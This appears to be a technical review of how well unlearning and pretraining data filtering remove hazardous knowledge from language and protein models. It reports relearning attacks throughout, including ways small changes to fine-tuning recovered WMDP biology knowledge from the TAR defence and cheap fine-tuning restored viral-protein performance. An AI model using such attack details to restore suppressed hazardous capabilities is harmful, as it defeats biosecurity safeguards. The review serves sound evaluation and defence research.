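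They first saw this pattern in a toy problem, where a simple classifier had to forget two groups of points on a plane, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B restored accuracy on A to only 30%, while relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

They then divided WMDP questions into two folds and tested Zephyr-7B. The attacker fine-tuned the model either on the questions in one fold or on the corresponding corpus, which is running text on the same material. The table gives accuracy on the other fold before and after the attack.

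| Relearned | Tested | Attack data | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU | "Recovery rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Questions | 29% → 45% | 28% → 43% | 0.95 |
| A | B | Corpus | 29% → 48% | 28% → 53% | 1.35 |
| B | A | Questions | 26% → 45% | 21% → 30% | 0.26 |
| B | A | Corpus | 26% → 51% | 21% → 41% | 0.66 |

The last column is easy to misread, because Qian and colleagues use the term "recovery rate" differently from Deeb and Roger. They divide the gain in accuracy after layered unlearning by the gain after ordinary unlearning, and count any starting accuracy below 25% as 25%. For fold A and an attack with questions, this gives

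(30 − 25) / (45 − 26) ≈ 0.26.

So 0.26 means that the attack gained about a quarter as much as it did against ordinary RMU, not that a quarter of the knowledge came back. The 1.35 means that the layered model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one to that attack.

An examiner who retrained the model on questions from B would find 30% accuracy on A, only five points above guessing, and might reasonably conclude that A was gone. The corpus attack raised accuracy on A to 41%. Most of the difference is unlikely to come from the corpus containing A's answers, though Qian and colleagues do not report a never-taught control that would test this. In the three-fold experiment, layered RMU models averaged 46.5% accuracy on the other folds after the corpus attack on one fold, compared with 38.5% after the attack with questions. When the underlying technique was SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO,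 the average was about 42% for both attacks. If the corpus had taught the answers, it should have raised accuracy more than the questions did in those models too.

The Years dataset shows still more clearly how a low score can mislead. Here Qian and colleagues divided the dates into three folds. After layered unlearning, accuracy on fold A was 29%. They then relearned different folds from questions and tested A again:

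| Facts in T | Accuracy on A, ordinary RMU | Accuracy on A, layered RMU |
|---|---|---|
| C | 54% | 29% |
| B | 56% | 40% |
| B and C | 62% | 43% |

The attack on the layered model recovered nothing when T was C alone, but accuracy on the same held-out dates rose to 43% when T was B and C together. The exact dates of other events could not have taught the model much about A, so the missing dates were probably still in the weights when the first attack failed.

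This asymmetry matters for the choice of split. Qian and colleagues always gave the attacker whole folds, the same ones they had used for unlearning. That is a fair test of protection against someone who has only the last facts in the sequence. To find out whether the weights still contain the facts, an examiner should draw T from every fold, still keeping questions from one source together. If the inhibitor explanation is right, relearning a few facts from A would disable the inhibitor for A and bring back the rest of that fold. Qian and colleagues did not test a mixed T, and until someone does, a low score on an early fold is weak evidence of removal.

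The method's developers found it sensitive to settings, and each extra fold adds another set of facts for the model to tell apart. Testing every combination of folds requires 2ᵏ − 2 attacks for k folds, or 14 with four folds, and varying the learning rate or other settings adds more.

### Small changes to an attack

An attack can also fail because of how the attacker ran it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined two defences meant to withstand fine-tuning. One was RepNoise, which RTT had already defeated. The other was Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which first unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model to resist attempts to restore it. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

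Qi and colleagues ran slightly modified tests on the public TAR models. Before an attack, the newer model scored about 25% on WMDP biology questions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ran three of the original attacks five times each, with different random seeds | The best run of each exceeded 60%, although TAR's developers had reported no recovery for two of them and about 45% for the third |
| Raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, then lowered it gradually | An attack that sometimes failed became consistently successful |
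| Used a standard training program instead of the original code | Attacks became more stable and generally more successful |
| Put the question in the model's chat format and read the full reply | An earlier TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning |

Picking the best of five runs inflates a score, but by much less than this. With 1,273 questions, the best of five random guessers would average only about 26%. Most of these attacks fine-tuned on the forget set, so that text could have taught the model some answers. To check, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR only on its retain set, the material its developers had chosen for the model to keep. Accuracy on the hazardous questions still largely recovered.

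They also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. In the first steps of some attacks, the gradients (which determine how far the weights move) became extremely large, and they suspect this damaged the model. Starting with smaller steps largely prevented the problem, and the attack worked. In such a case, low accuracy on V is evidence of failed training, not of missing facts. An examiner can detect many of these failures by also reporting accuracy on T after the attack. If the model has not learned the facts it trained on, its score on V is weak evidence of what it still knows.

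Averaging results across attacks can also hide a successful attack, and an attacker needs only one that works. TAR's main table gave the average over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data.

The problem extends beyond fine-tuning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), published in November, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that forgetting had succeeded, but changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results.

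### Why skills resist the method

All of these tests concern facts that an examiner can divide into independent parts. Skills are much harder to divide.

Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty without any hazardous content. In *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 81 sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They hold out 24 and fine-tune a model on the other 57 with altered answers. Under one rule, each answer is the true sum plus 18, so 5 + 3 gives 26. A model that can already add can work out the 18 from the examples and then answer all 24 held-out questions without ever having to store those answers.

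The toolkit pairs this rule with a control in which every sum gets its own random offset between 1 and 18, so a model can learn only the range of the held-out answers from the 57 training answers. A model that adds correctly and guesses the offset would get about 1 question in 18 right, or between one and two of the 24. The manual reports no results. An examiner can safely divide questions with random offsets between T and V, as with invented birthdays, but not questions that share a rule, because the rule connects every question to every other.

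Suppose a developer tries to unlearn addition itself, and an attacker fine-tunes the model on 57 correct sums. If the model then solves the other 24, fine-tuning may have uncovered an ability that was still there, or it may have taught the model to add. Grouping questions that test the same thing can't show which happened, because all 81 depend on the same procedure and would fall into one group, leaving none to hold out.

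A never-taught control does not solve the problem either, because it would legitimately learn to add from the same 57 examples. If it reached 90% on the held-out sums and the original model reached 95%, the corrected recovery would depend on a difference of five points, or about one question out of 24. The examiner could compare how quickly the two models learn, but that would reintroduce the weaknesses of relearning time as a measure.

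Programming raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Someone who practises finding errors in ten short programs will usually get better at finding them in an eleventh, even if the programs share no lines of code. An examiner can still test separate facts that programmers need, such as the name of a command, but a model that lost all of those facts could still program if it had a manual.

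## 2025 and 2026: testing models whose training data was filtered

An unlearned model was originally trained on the facts in V, so its weights may still contain them. With filtered data, the developer removes the documents that state the facts in T and V before training, so the model should never have learned them. If the filter worked, fine-tuning on T can't recover the facts in V, and it should raise accuracy on V only by giving the model practice with the question format.

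A larger rise means something else supplied the answers. Suppose a developer filters out the dates of twentieth-century events, and an examiner fine-tunes the model on some of these dates and then asks when Juan Carlos I became king. The filter may have missed a document that gives the year. The model may instead infer the year from related knowledge, such as the date 1975 on the first coins with the king's portrait. Or T may leak the answer through a question that asks in which year Spain again had a king.

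These causes are easier to separate when the developer still has the training data. Searching the data for the answers to V should reveal most of what the filter missed. If the search finds nothing, the examiner can fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on unrelated questions in the same format. Because this copy is not trained on T, a leak from T cannot help it answer V, though related knowledge still may.

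### The filtered model as a control

When the facts are real, a filtered model is also the natural never-taught control for an unlearned one. The full comparison uses three models with the same architecture and the same amount of training. The original learned from all the data, the unlearned model is a changed copy of the original, and the filtered model learned from data without T and V. The examiner fine-tunes all three on the same T and plots their accuracy on V as the fine-tuning goes on. The original's curve shows how well a model with the knowledge can do. The filtered model's curve shows how much a model without it gains from leakage, format practice and the choice of checkpoint. If A_O, A_U and A_F are the accuracies of the original, unlearned and filtered models, then

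Share recovered = (A_U − A_F) / (A_O − A_F).

This is the corrected recovery rate with the filtered model's score as the baseline. The table gives four invented outcomes.

| Original | Unlearned | Filtered | Share recovered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 68% | 31% | 90% | Unlearning hid most of the facts |
| 72% | 32% | 31% | 2% | Unlearning removed most of them, or the attack was too weak |
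| 72% | 68% | 66% | 33% | T gives away most of V, and the share is too unstable to use |
| 72% | 27% | 40% | Below 0 | Unlearning damaged the model or made it hard to train |

Without the filtered model, the first and third rows would look the same. In the third row, the filtered model does almost as well as the unlearned one, even though it was never trained on the facts. In the last row, the unlearned model learns less from T than the filtered model does. It is probably failing to learn at all, so its low score is weak evidence about whether the facts were removed. Without the filtered model for comparison, that row would look like a successful removal.

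The filtered model is an imperfect control. If the filter missed some of V, the model scores too high, which makes the share too low. Filters also remove harmless text around their target, which can leave the filtered model less able than an unlearned model to use a hint in T. That lowers its score and makes the share too high. Using two controls, one trained on strictly filtered data and one on more loosely filtered data, would show how much these errors matter.

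The main obstacle is the cost of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*. But they published both their unfiltered and filtered models, so other researchers can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and use the filtered one as a control without paying for pretraining.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The weak filter worked the same way for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let some through.

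O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP biology questions in three ways. The first used all the questions, and the second left out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The third presented each option separately and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. Guessing scores 25% in each case.

| Filter | All questions | Without known shortcuts | Options not shown |
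|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak | 41.16% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strong | 39.91% | 34.68% | 24.44% |

The filtered models scored little better than chance with the options hidden, but with the options shown they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, even on the questions without known shortcuts. They may have had some related knowledge, or the options may still have contained clues that the screening missed. The near-chance scores in the last column make clues the more likely explanation, although that format is harder and could miss partial knowledge. Either way, an unlearned model that scores 34% on the shortcut-free questions does no better than a model that was never trained on most of the relevant documents. Using 25% as the baseline would wrongly suggest that the unlearned model has hidden knowledge.

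For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP biology forget set. They did not separate this text from the test questions. The forget set includes papers that the question writers used, and Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper, so outside researchers cannot group the questions by source. O'Brien and colleagues did use a grouped split when they trained their classifier, keeping each paper and all its rewritten versions on the same side of the split.

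They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected after training. That claim holds despite the overlap between the text and the questions, because text that contains the answers should have made recovery easier. The filtered models may be even more resistant to text without the answers. But the overlap means the attack can't be used to find out what the filter missed, since anything the model gained could have come from the papers themselves.

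The durability of this safeguard is open to interpretation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment as showing that 10,000 fine-tuning steps are enough to restore the lost performance, at an estimated computing cost of less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a small amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, but they expect good fine-tuning data to be harder to obtain than computing power.

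A smaller experiment in *Deep Ignorance* comes much closer to the three-curve comparison. O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model, which changes a finished model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a different direction from before. They then fine-tuned the circuit-broken model and the filtered ones on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles they chose because it was unrelated to the hazardous subject. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The unchanged scores suggest that the circuit-broken model did not learn the answers from WikiText, so the knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

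They also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so their low scores without it reflect missing facts rather than a general inability to answer such questions. Filtered models that had also gone through Circuit Breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. An examiner can use this as a quick check on any unlearned model. For example, the examiner can supply a paragraph that says Juan Carlos became king in 1975 and then ask for the year. If the model still gets it wrong, its failure without the paragraph is little evidence that the fact has been removed.

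Two further results show that a filtered model can improve on a test without learning the answers. In one, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. These changes also raised scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden, so the models had probably become better at exploiting the options.

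In the other, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information and added the results to the last stage of training. They hoped this would make the correct information harder to learn, but the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models pick up on clues in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, because the milder version was meant to leave basic biology intact. If their suspicion is right, even a T with no information about V can raise accuracy on V. A filtered control given the same T would show this gain.

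### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic published a smaller test in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They describe the models' size only as "medium". They compared six ways of finding harmful documents, from searching for listed names to having a large model judge each text, and chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

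Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the result may not carry over to a model with much more knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered model to see whether the knowledge would return, so they had no fine-tuning text to separate from the test questions. They leave this test to future work. The filtered model would also be a poor choice as a control that was never taught the knowledge, because it kept so much of the margin.

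Chen and colleagues used WMDP both to compare their classifiers and to test the trained models. For the classifier comparison, they had a Claude model answer WMDP questions and used the answers as examples of harmful documents. Despite this overlap, the classifier results were not a good guide to the trained models' WMDP scores. A large model with written instructions did best on the artificial documents, but when they added it to the filter as a second stage, the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly.

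They also chose the final filter by its effect on WMDP and reported the headline result at one of several thresholds. Like picking the best checkpoint by its score on V, this can make the filtering look more effective than it is, and even a small bias matters when the differences are a few points.

### When the corpus does not match the questions

*Deep Ignorance* relied on the WMDP forget set for both its filter and its main attack, assuming that the set covers what the questions test. The keyword search in *SHRED* found matches for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable for biology but not for cybersecurity.

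Both figures are only a rough guide to coverage. A search for "1948" would find an article about the London Olympics but miss a document that gives the WHO's founding as three years after the end of the Second World War.

The low cybersecurity figure means that filtering with a list of terms drawn from the forget set could leave the sources of many test questions in the training data. The filtered model would then still answer those questions, and a reader might wrongly blame filtering itself instead of the list.

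The mismatch affects relearning tests differently in each subject. Fine-tuning on the biology forget set may teach many of the test answers directly, so interpreting a recovery on those questions requires a control that was never taught the knowledge. The cybersecurity forget set supplies fewer answers. If an unlearned model recovers on questions whose answers appear nowhere in that set, hidden knowledge is a more convincing explanation. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because the text may have been too loosely related to the questions to bring the knowledge back.

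An examiner could use the mismatch by reporting questions whose answers were found in the fine-tuning text separately from questions whose answers a careful search did not find there. Only the second group can serve as V. The search would have to cover meanings as well as keywords, and a person would have to check the doubtful cases.

### Distilled models

A developer who has only a finished model can use distillation to imitate a filtered one. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). If the teacher has unlearned a fact well enough never to state it, the student does not encounter the fact in the teacher's outputs and should end up close to a model that was never trained on it.

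O'Brien and colleagues describe *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) as a proof of concept for suppressing a capability by training on curated data. They report that its conclusions about resistance to fine-tuning are similar to their own for filtered models. However, Lee and colleagues' evidence covers a much smaller range. Their distilled models had at most 500 million parameters, and their attacks lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The similar results therefore do not show that a distilled model would resist fine-tuning for as long as a filtered one.

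Adding the student as a fourth curve would test how closely it matches the filtered model. If both improve equally on V after the same fine-tuning on T, the student has probably learned nothing from the teacher that helps with V. If the student improves faster, that would suggest that traces of the knowledge passed through the teacher's outputs. This could happen even if the teacher never gives a right answer. Suppose the teacher declines to say when Juan Carlos became king but still gives 1975 a slightly higher probability than 1973. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn that difference.

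### Biological models

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Many developers release the weights, and some leave the sequences of certain viruses out of the training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of open models such as Evo 2, a DNA model, rely on this filtering to prevent misuse.

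Scale AI and several research groups tested data filtering in 2025 with an evaluation framework called BioRiskEval. They report that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models and that common techniques can recover it. If a model never saw the excluded sequences, this knowledge must come from gaps in the filter, related sequences that stayed in the data, or the test.

Which of these is most likely depends on how similar the test sequences are to those used for recovery. Two sequences from the same virus species can be nearly identical, so a model trained on one may predict the other even if it had no knowledge of the species beforehand. Sequences that share only a genus are generally less similar, and those that share only a family are less similar still. A gain on a family absent from the recovery data is therefore much better evidence of persisting knowledge than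 a gain on a new sequence from a species in that data.

Maiwald and colleagues point out another difficulty in testing Evo 2. An earlier study improved some of its capabilities by fine-tuning it on excluded viral genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows what share of the capability lost to filtering this restored. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore trained filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

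One filter removed all viral proteins, which were 0.88% of the data. A second filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble them, for a total of 4.77%. Maiwald and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how well the models filled in viral proteins. Cross-entropy is higher when a model gives the right amino acid a lower probability. Removing the viral proteins raised it by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest, where the increase is equivalent to choosing among about 19% more equally likely amino acids. Results on non-viral proteins barely changed.

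Removing the non-viral relatives as well raised cross-entropy in the largest model by another 0.086, about a third of the combined effect. This increase directly measures how much the model trained without viral proteins had relied on their relatives to predict them. In the smallest model, removing the relatives made almost no difference, so an examiner who uses a filtered model as a control can expect related knowledge to matter more as models grow.

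Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every size, performance returned to the unfiltered level or very close to it. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79 in computing and used at most 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining. Larger models improved faster per step but cost more to restore, because filtering had reduced their performance more. The number of fine-tuning tokens needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, also rose with model size, which contradicts an earlier result for language models.

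### What transferred between related proteins

The strictness of the split varied between their experiments.

| What separated training from test | What transferred |
|---|---|
| Single sequences, less than 80% identical, from the same virus families | Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored performance |
| Groups of related proteins, less than 30% identical, though families could be on both sides | Training on laboratory measurements restored part of the performance |
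| Whole virus families | Training on the other families did little to make up for the missing ones |

The first row shows that someone with the removed data can restore the model with little effort. That effort is the right measure of whether filtering protects an open model, but the result does not show that the filtered model had hidden knowledge. Proteins from one family can fall well below the 80% limit and still be similar, so the fine-tuning data could have taught the model much of what it needed for the test.

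Based on the published counts, a small leak between the fine-tuning and test sets is also possible. After making the filtered datasets, Maiwald and colleagues found another 9,766 close relatives of the test proteins and removed them from the unfiltered model's training data. The fine-tuning set still has 434,907 proteins, the same number as before that step. If it still included the relatives, the restored models had an advantage that the unfiltered ones lacked, and recovery looked slightly easier than it was. However, Maiwald and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the test set before scoring, which may have solved the problem.

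The second row comes from a test of how well the largest models predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues linked proteins that shared an identifier or at least 30% of their sequence, treated each connected component as a group, and kept each group on one side of the train-test split. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and filtered models on the same laboratory measurements and tested both on other viral proteins. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking of the mutations and the measured ranking. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one.

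How much of that gap the training closed depends on which version of the unfiltered model is the baseline. The first column of figures uses the model before fine-tuning, and the second uses it after the same fine-tuning.

| Measurements used for training | Gap closed, unfiltered model not fine-tuned | Gap closed, both models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-viral proteins only | 63% | 22% |
| Viral and non-viral proteins | 82% | 46% |

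Most of the improvement in the first row was a general gain that also appeared in the unfiltered model. An examiner who did not fine-tune the unfiltered model too would have overstated the recovery almost threefold. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, where the viral proteins were unrelated to those in the training measurements. The figures on that benchmark were 33% and 20% for non-viral proteins, and 51% and 39% for the mixture. It had only five groups of related proteins, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

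Maiwald and colleagues removed some whole virus families from the training data of models with 650 million parameters, which still learned from many other viruses. Performance fell mainly on the removed families. Most of the apparent losses in the remaining families were in those with few test sequences, where the estimates are noisy. These results suggest that little knowledge transfers from one family to another.

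The average result behind that conclusion depends heavily on one family, the retroviruses. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss among families with enough test sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

In another experiment, they left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, and performance on the other families recovered with about as much fine-tuning as before. They don't report a separate score for retroviruses. That score would provide the strictest form of the grouped test, because it would show whether training on some families restores performance on a family that was in none of the model's training data.

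When the train-test split separates individual sequences, a filtered model that never saw the viral proteins reaches the original model's level after fine-tuning. The same recovery in an unlearned model would therefore not be evidence of hidden knowledge. When the split separates whole protein families, the filtered model should improve much less during fine-tuning, so a rise in the unlearned model's performance would be some evidence that it retained knowledge of the viral proteins.

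## 2025 and 2026: new unlearning methods, and how well their splits separate sources

RTT began as a test that outsiders ran on finished unlearning methods. By 2025, developers were designing methods to withstand relearning, as the MIT group did with Layered Unlearning, and some now choose their settings based on the model's score after the attack. Three recent methods withstood relearning far better than those of 2024. It is harder to tell how much knowledge they removed, because their developers split questions or passages without grouping them by source and reported no never-taught control.

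### Changing what an attacker's fine-tuning leaves alone

Unlearning one fact can disturb many others. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the weight change that would make a small Llama model forget "The capital of France is Paris" with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and found a similarity of 84%. They concluded that ordinary unlearning mostly damages what related facts have in common, such as the meaning of "capital". An attacker who trains the model on any related fact repairs this shared part, which also restores the forgotten fact.

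CIR takes out the shared part before changing the model. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each weight update is a product of two vectors, the activation that enters a layer and the gradient that comes back from the layer's output. CIR removes the average activation and the main directions of variation, which leaves

a′ = a − Σᵢ (a · vᵢ) vᵢ,

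where a is the activation and the vᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If a is (5, 1) and the only common direction is (1, 0), then a′ is (0, 1). CIR filters the gradient in the same way and builds the update from what remains of both. Sondej and Yang paired it with a training objective called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the model's MLP layers, where much of its factual knowledge seems to reside, away from their original values.

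In 50 unlearning runs, an attack usually reversed only the unlearning that took place after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang use this to explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% drop in accuracy on retained questions, found that unlearning had almost no lasting effect. The comparison is loose because loss and accuracy are different measures, but the result is still a good reason to stop unlearning early.

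In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how much of the unlearning an attack reverses in each direction. For a direction v, they calculated

Recovery ratio = (h_U − h_R) · v / (h_U − h_O) · v,

where h_O, h_U and h_R are the activations of the original model, the unlearned model and the unlearned model after the attack. The ratio was often above 90% in the dominant directions, where activations vary most, and much lower in the minor ones. A simplified analysis of training gives the approximate relation

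Recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, t is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. By the time a direction has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2%. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss. CIR filters the weight update instead, so a developer can use both.

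*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) simplified the procedure. The method first fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the forget set to bring out the knowledge. It then adds up the weight changes for the whole forget set, weakens the 512 strongest directions in the total, applies the result in a single step and discards the added weights. In a simulated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of the attacker's weight change within the main directions of the forget set's activations fell in the top 50 directions. The same share was 33% to 41% for the weight changes made by older unlearning methods and about 6% for those made by RepSelect.

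Sondej and colleagues also derive how much an idealised attack can overlap with the unlearning. If the method avoids the k strongest directions completely, and the attacker's data produce weight changes with the same structure as the forget set, the overlapping share of the attack is

Σ_{i>k} σᵢ² / Σᵢ σᵢ².

Here each σᵢ is the strength of one direction in the forget set's total weight change. If the strengths are 10, 5, 1 and 1, and k = 2, the share is 2/127, or 1.6%.

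These results explain why fine-tuning fails to reverse the unlearning, but they do not show that the facts have left the weights. The score on V would be just as low if the knowledge were still there and the attack could not reach the changes that suppress it. The relation for the recovery ratio even implies that every direction eventually recovers. Xiao and colleagues answer that the minor directions differ from one example to the next, so an attacker's training signals average out and longer training on related facts would not help. If they are right, RTT is a poor test of this kind of method, because RTT relies on related facts.

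Both groups therefore tried attacks aimed at their own methods. Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on T. With CIR and MCU together, accuracy on V reached 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. They consider this attack strictly stronger than RTT, but in cybersecurity it recovered less than RTT's 31.6%. Sondej and colleagues confined an attacker's updates to the weak directions that RepSelect uses, which also recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. These results are some evidence that knowing the method does not make an attack easy. They are weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because both attacks learned from the same kind of data as the ordinary attack.

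Testing a model known to still contain the facts would be a better check. A researcher could repeat Deeb and Roger's test with invented birthdays fixed in the lower layers, applying MCU or RepSelect to the upper layers. If RTT then failed to recover the birthdays, its failure on other models treated with the same method would be weak evidence of removal.

### Accuracy before and after the attack

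The developers of all three methods started from WMDP-Deduped and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, leaving 189 on biology and 298 on cybersecurity. The CIR and MCU experiments also excluded questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered worse than chance, leaving 144 on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. In both experiments, the developers unlearned all the tested facts, gave the attacker 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. Sondej and Yang first set aside about a fifth of the questions for developing CIR, so their final test had only about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions. The MCU test had about 29 and 41.

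Accuracy in these experiments is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. A model that gives it 60% on one question and 30% on another scores 45%. This measure captures partial knowledge that a count of right answers would miss, but it makes the scores hard to compare directly with Deeb and Roger's. The table shows accuracy on V before and after RTT in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, who also used the Years dataset of historical dates.

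| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 30.7% → 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
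| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Every method brought accuracy close to chance before the attack, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown little difference between them. The differences became clear only after the attack. The last combination also did little damage to the model's other knowledge, with MMLU scores between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Plain RMU had reduced MMLU scores to 52.8% in the cybersecurity experiment and 45.5% in the biology one.

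Xiao and colleagues do not give the original model's accuracy after RTT, which is needed to calculate the recovery rate that Deeb and Roger used. The corrected recovery can be used instead, with 25% as the accuracy from guessing and the original model's accuracy before the attack. By this measure, 94% of the cybersecurity knowledge and 87% of the biology knowledge returned after MLP Breaking alone. Adding CIR reduced these figures to 37% and 12%, and adding MCU as well reduced them to 20% and 4%. All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because fine-tuning can raise a model above its starting level. For example, accuracy on biology after gradient ascent and RTT was 69.0%, five points higher than the original model's accuracy without an attack.

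The cybersecurity accuracy that remains may come from clues in the questions rather than knowledge of the answers. Sondej and Yang looked for patterns in 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on CIR. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 1 of the other 7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. In one question, the name of a software setting almost describes what the setting does. A never-taught control would test this explanation better than a search for patterns, because it would use the same clues.

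The gap between the scores before and after an attack can also be misleading. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR and MLP Breaking narrowed it from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that improvement came from lower accuracy after the attack. The rest came from a higher starting score, because CIR without MCU had pushed accuracy down to 20.2%, below random guessing. Xiao and colleagues recognise this problem and compare models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. MCU still helped, lowering the score after RTT from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

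These differences are based on few questions. With 41 independent right-or-wrong answers, an accuracy of 31.6% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, though averaging probabilities probably narrows it somewhat. The fall from the original model's 57.6% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the best methods is less certain. When Xiao and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-8B, adding MCU also lowered the scores after the attack in all three datasets. This suggests that the effect isn't specific to one model, but the questions were the same.

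The full results also include CIR and MLP Breaking with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a combination missing from the main comparison. SAM trains a model so that small weight changes do not easily undo what it has learned. The combination left cybersecurity accuracy at 28.5% after RTT, better than the 31.6% with MCU. MCU did better on biology and on the dates, so it has the stronger record overall.

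### What "4 to 40 times" measures

Sondej and colleagues report a drop in answer probability 4 to 40 times larger than with the best older method. They used a different score, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the successive tokens of the right answer. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 40% and 10%, the score is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. The attacker fine-tuned the model on short statements of the facts behind half of the questions, and the test used the other half, which was 95 questions for biology or 149 for cybersecurity.

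The following scores come from the biology test on Llama-3.1-8B. NPO is the strongest of the older methods there.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop from the original after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% | None |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% | 2.0 points |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% | 13.0 points |

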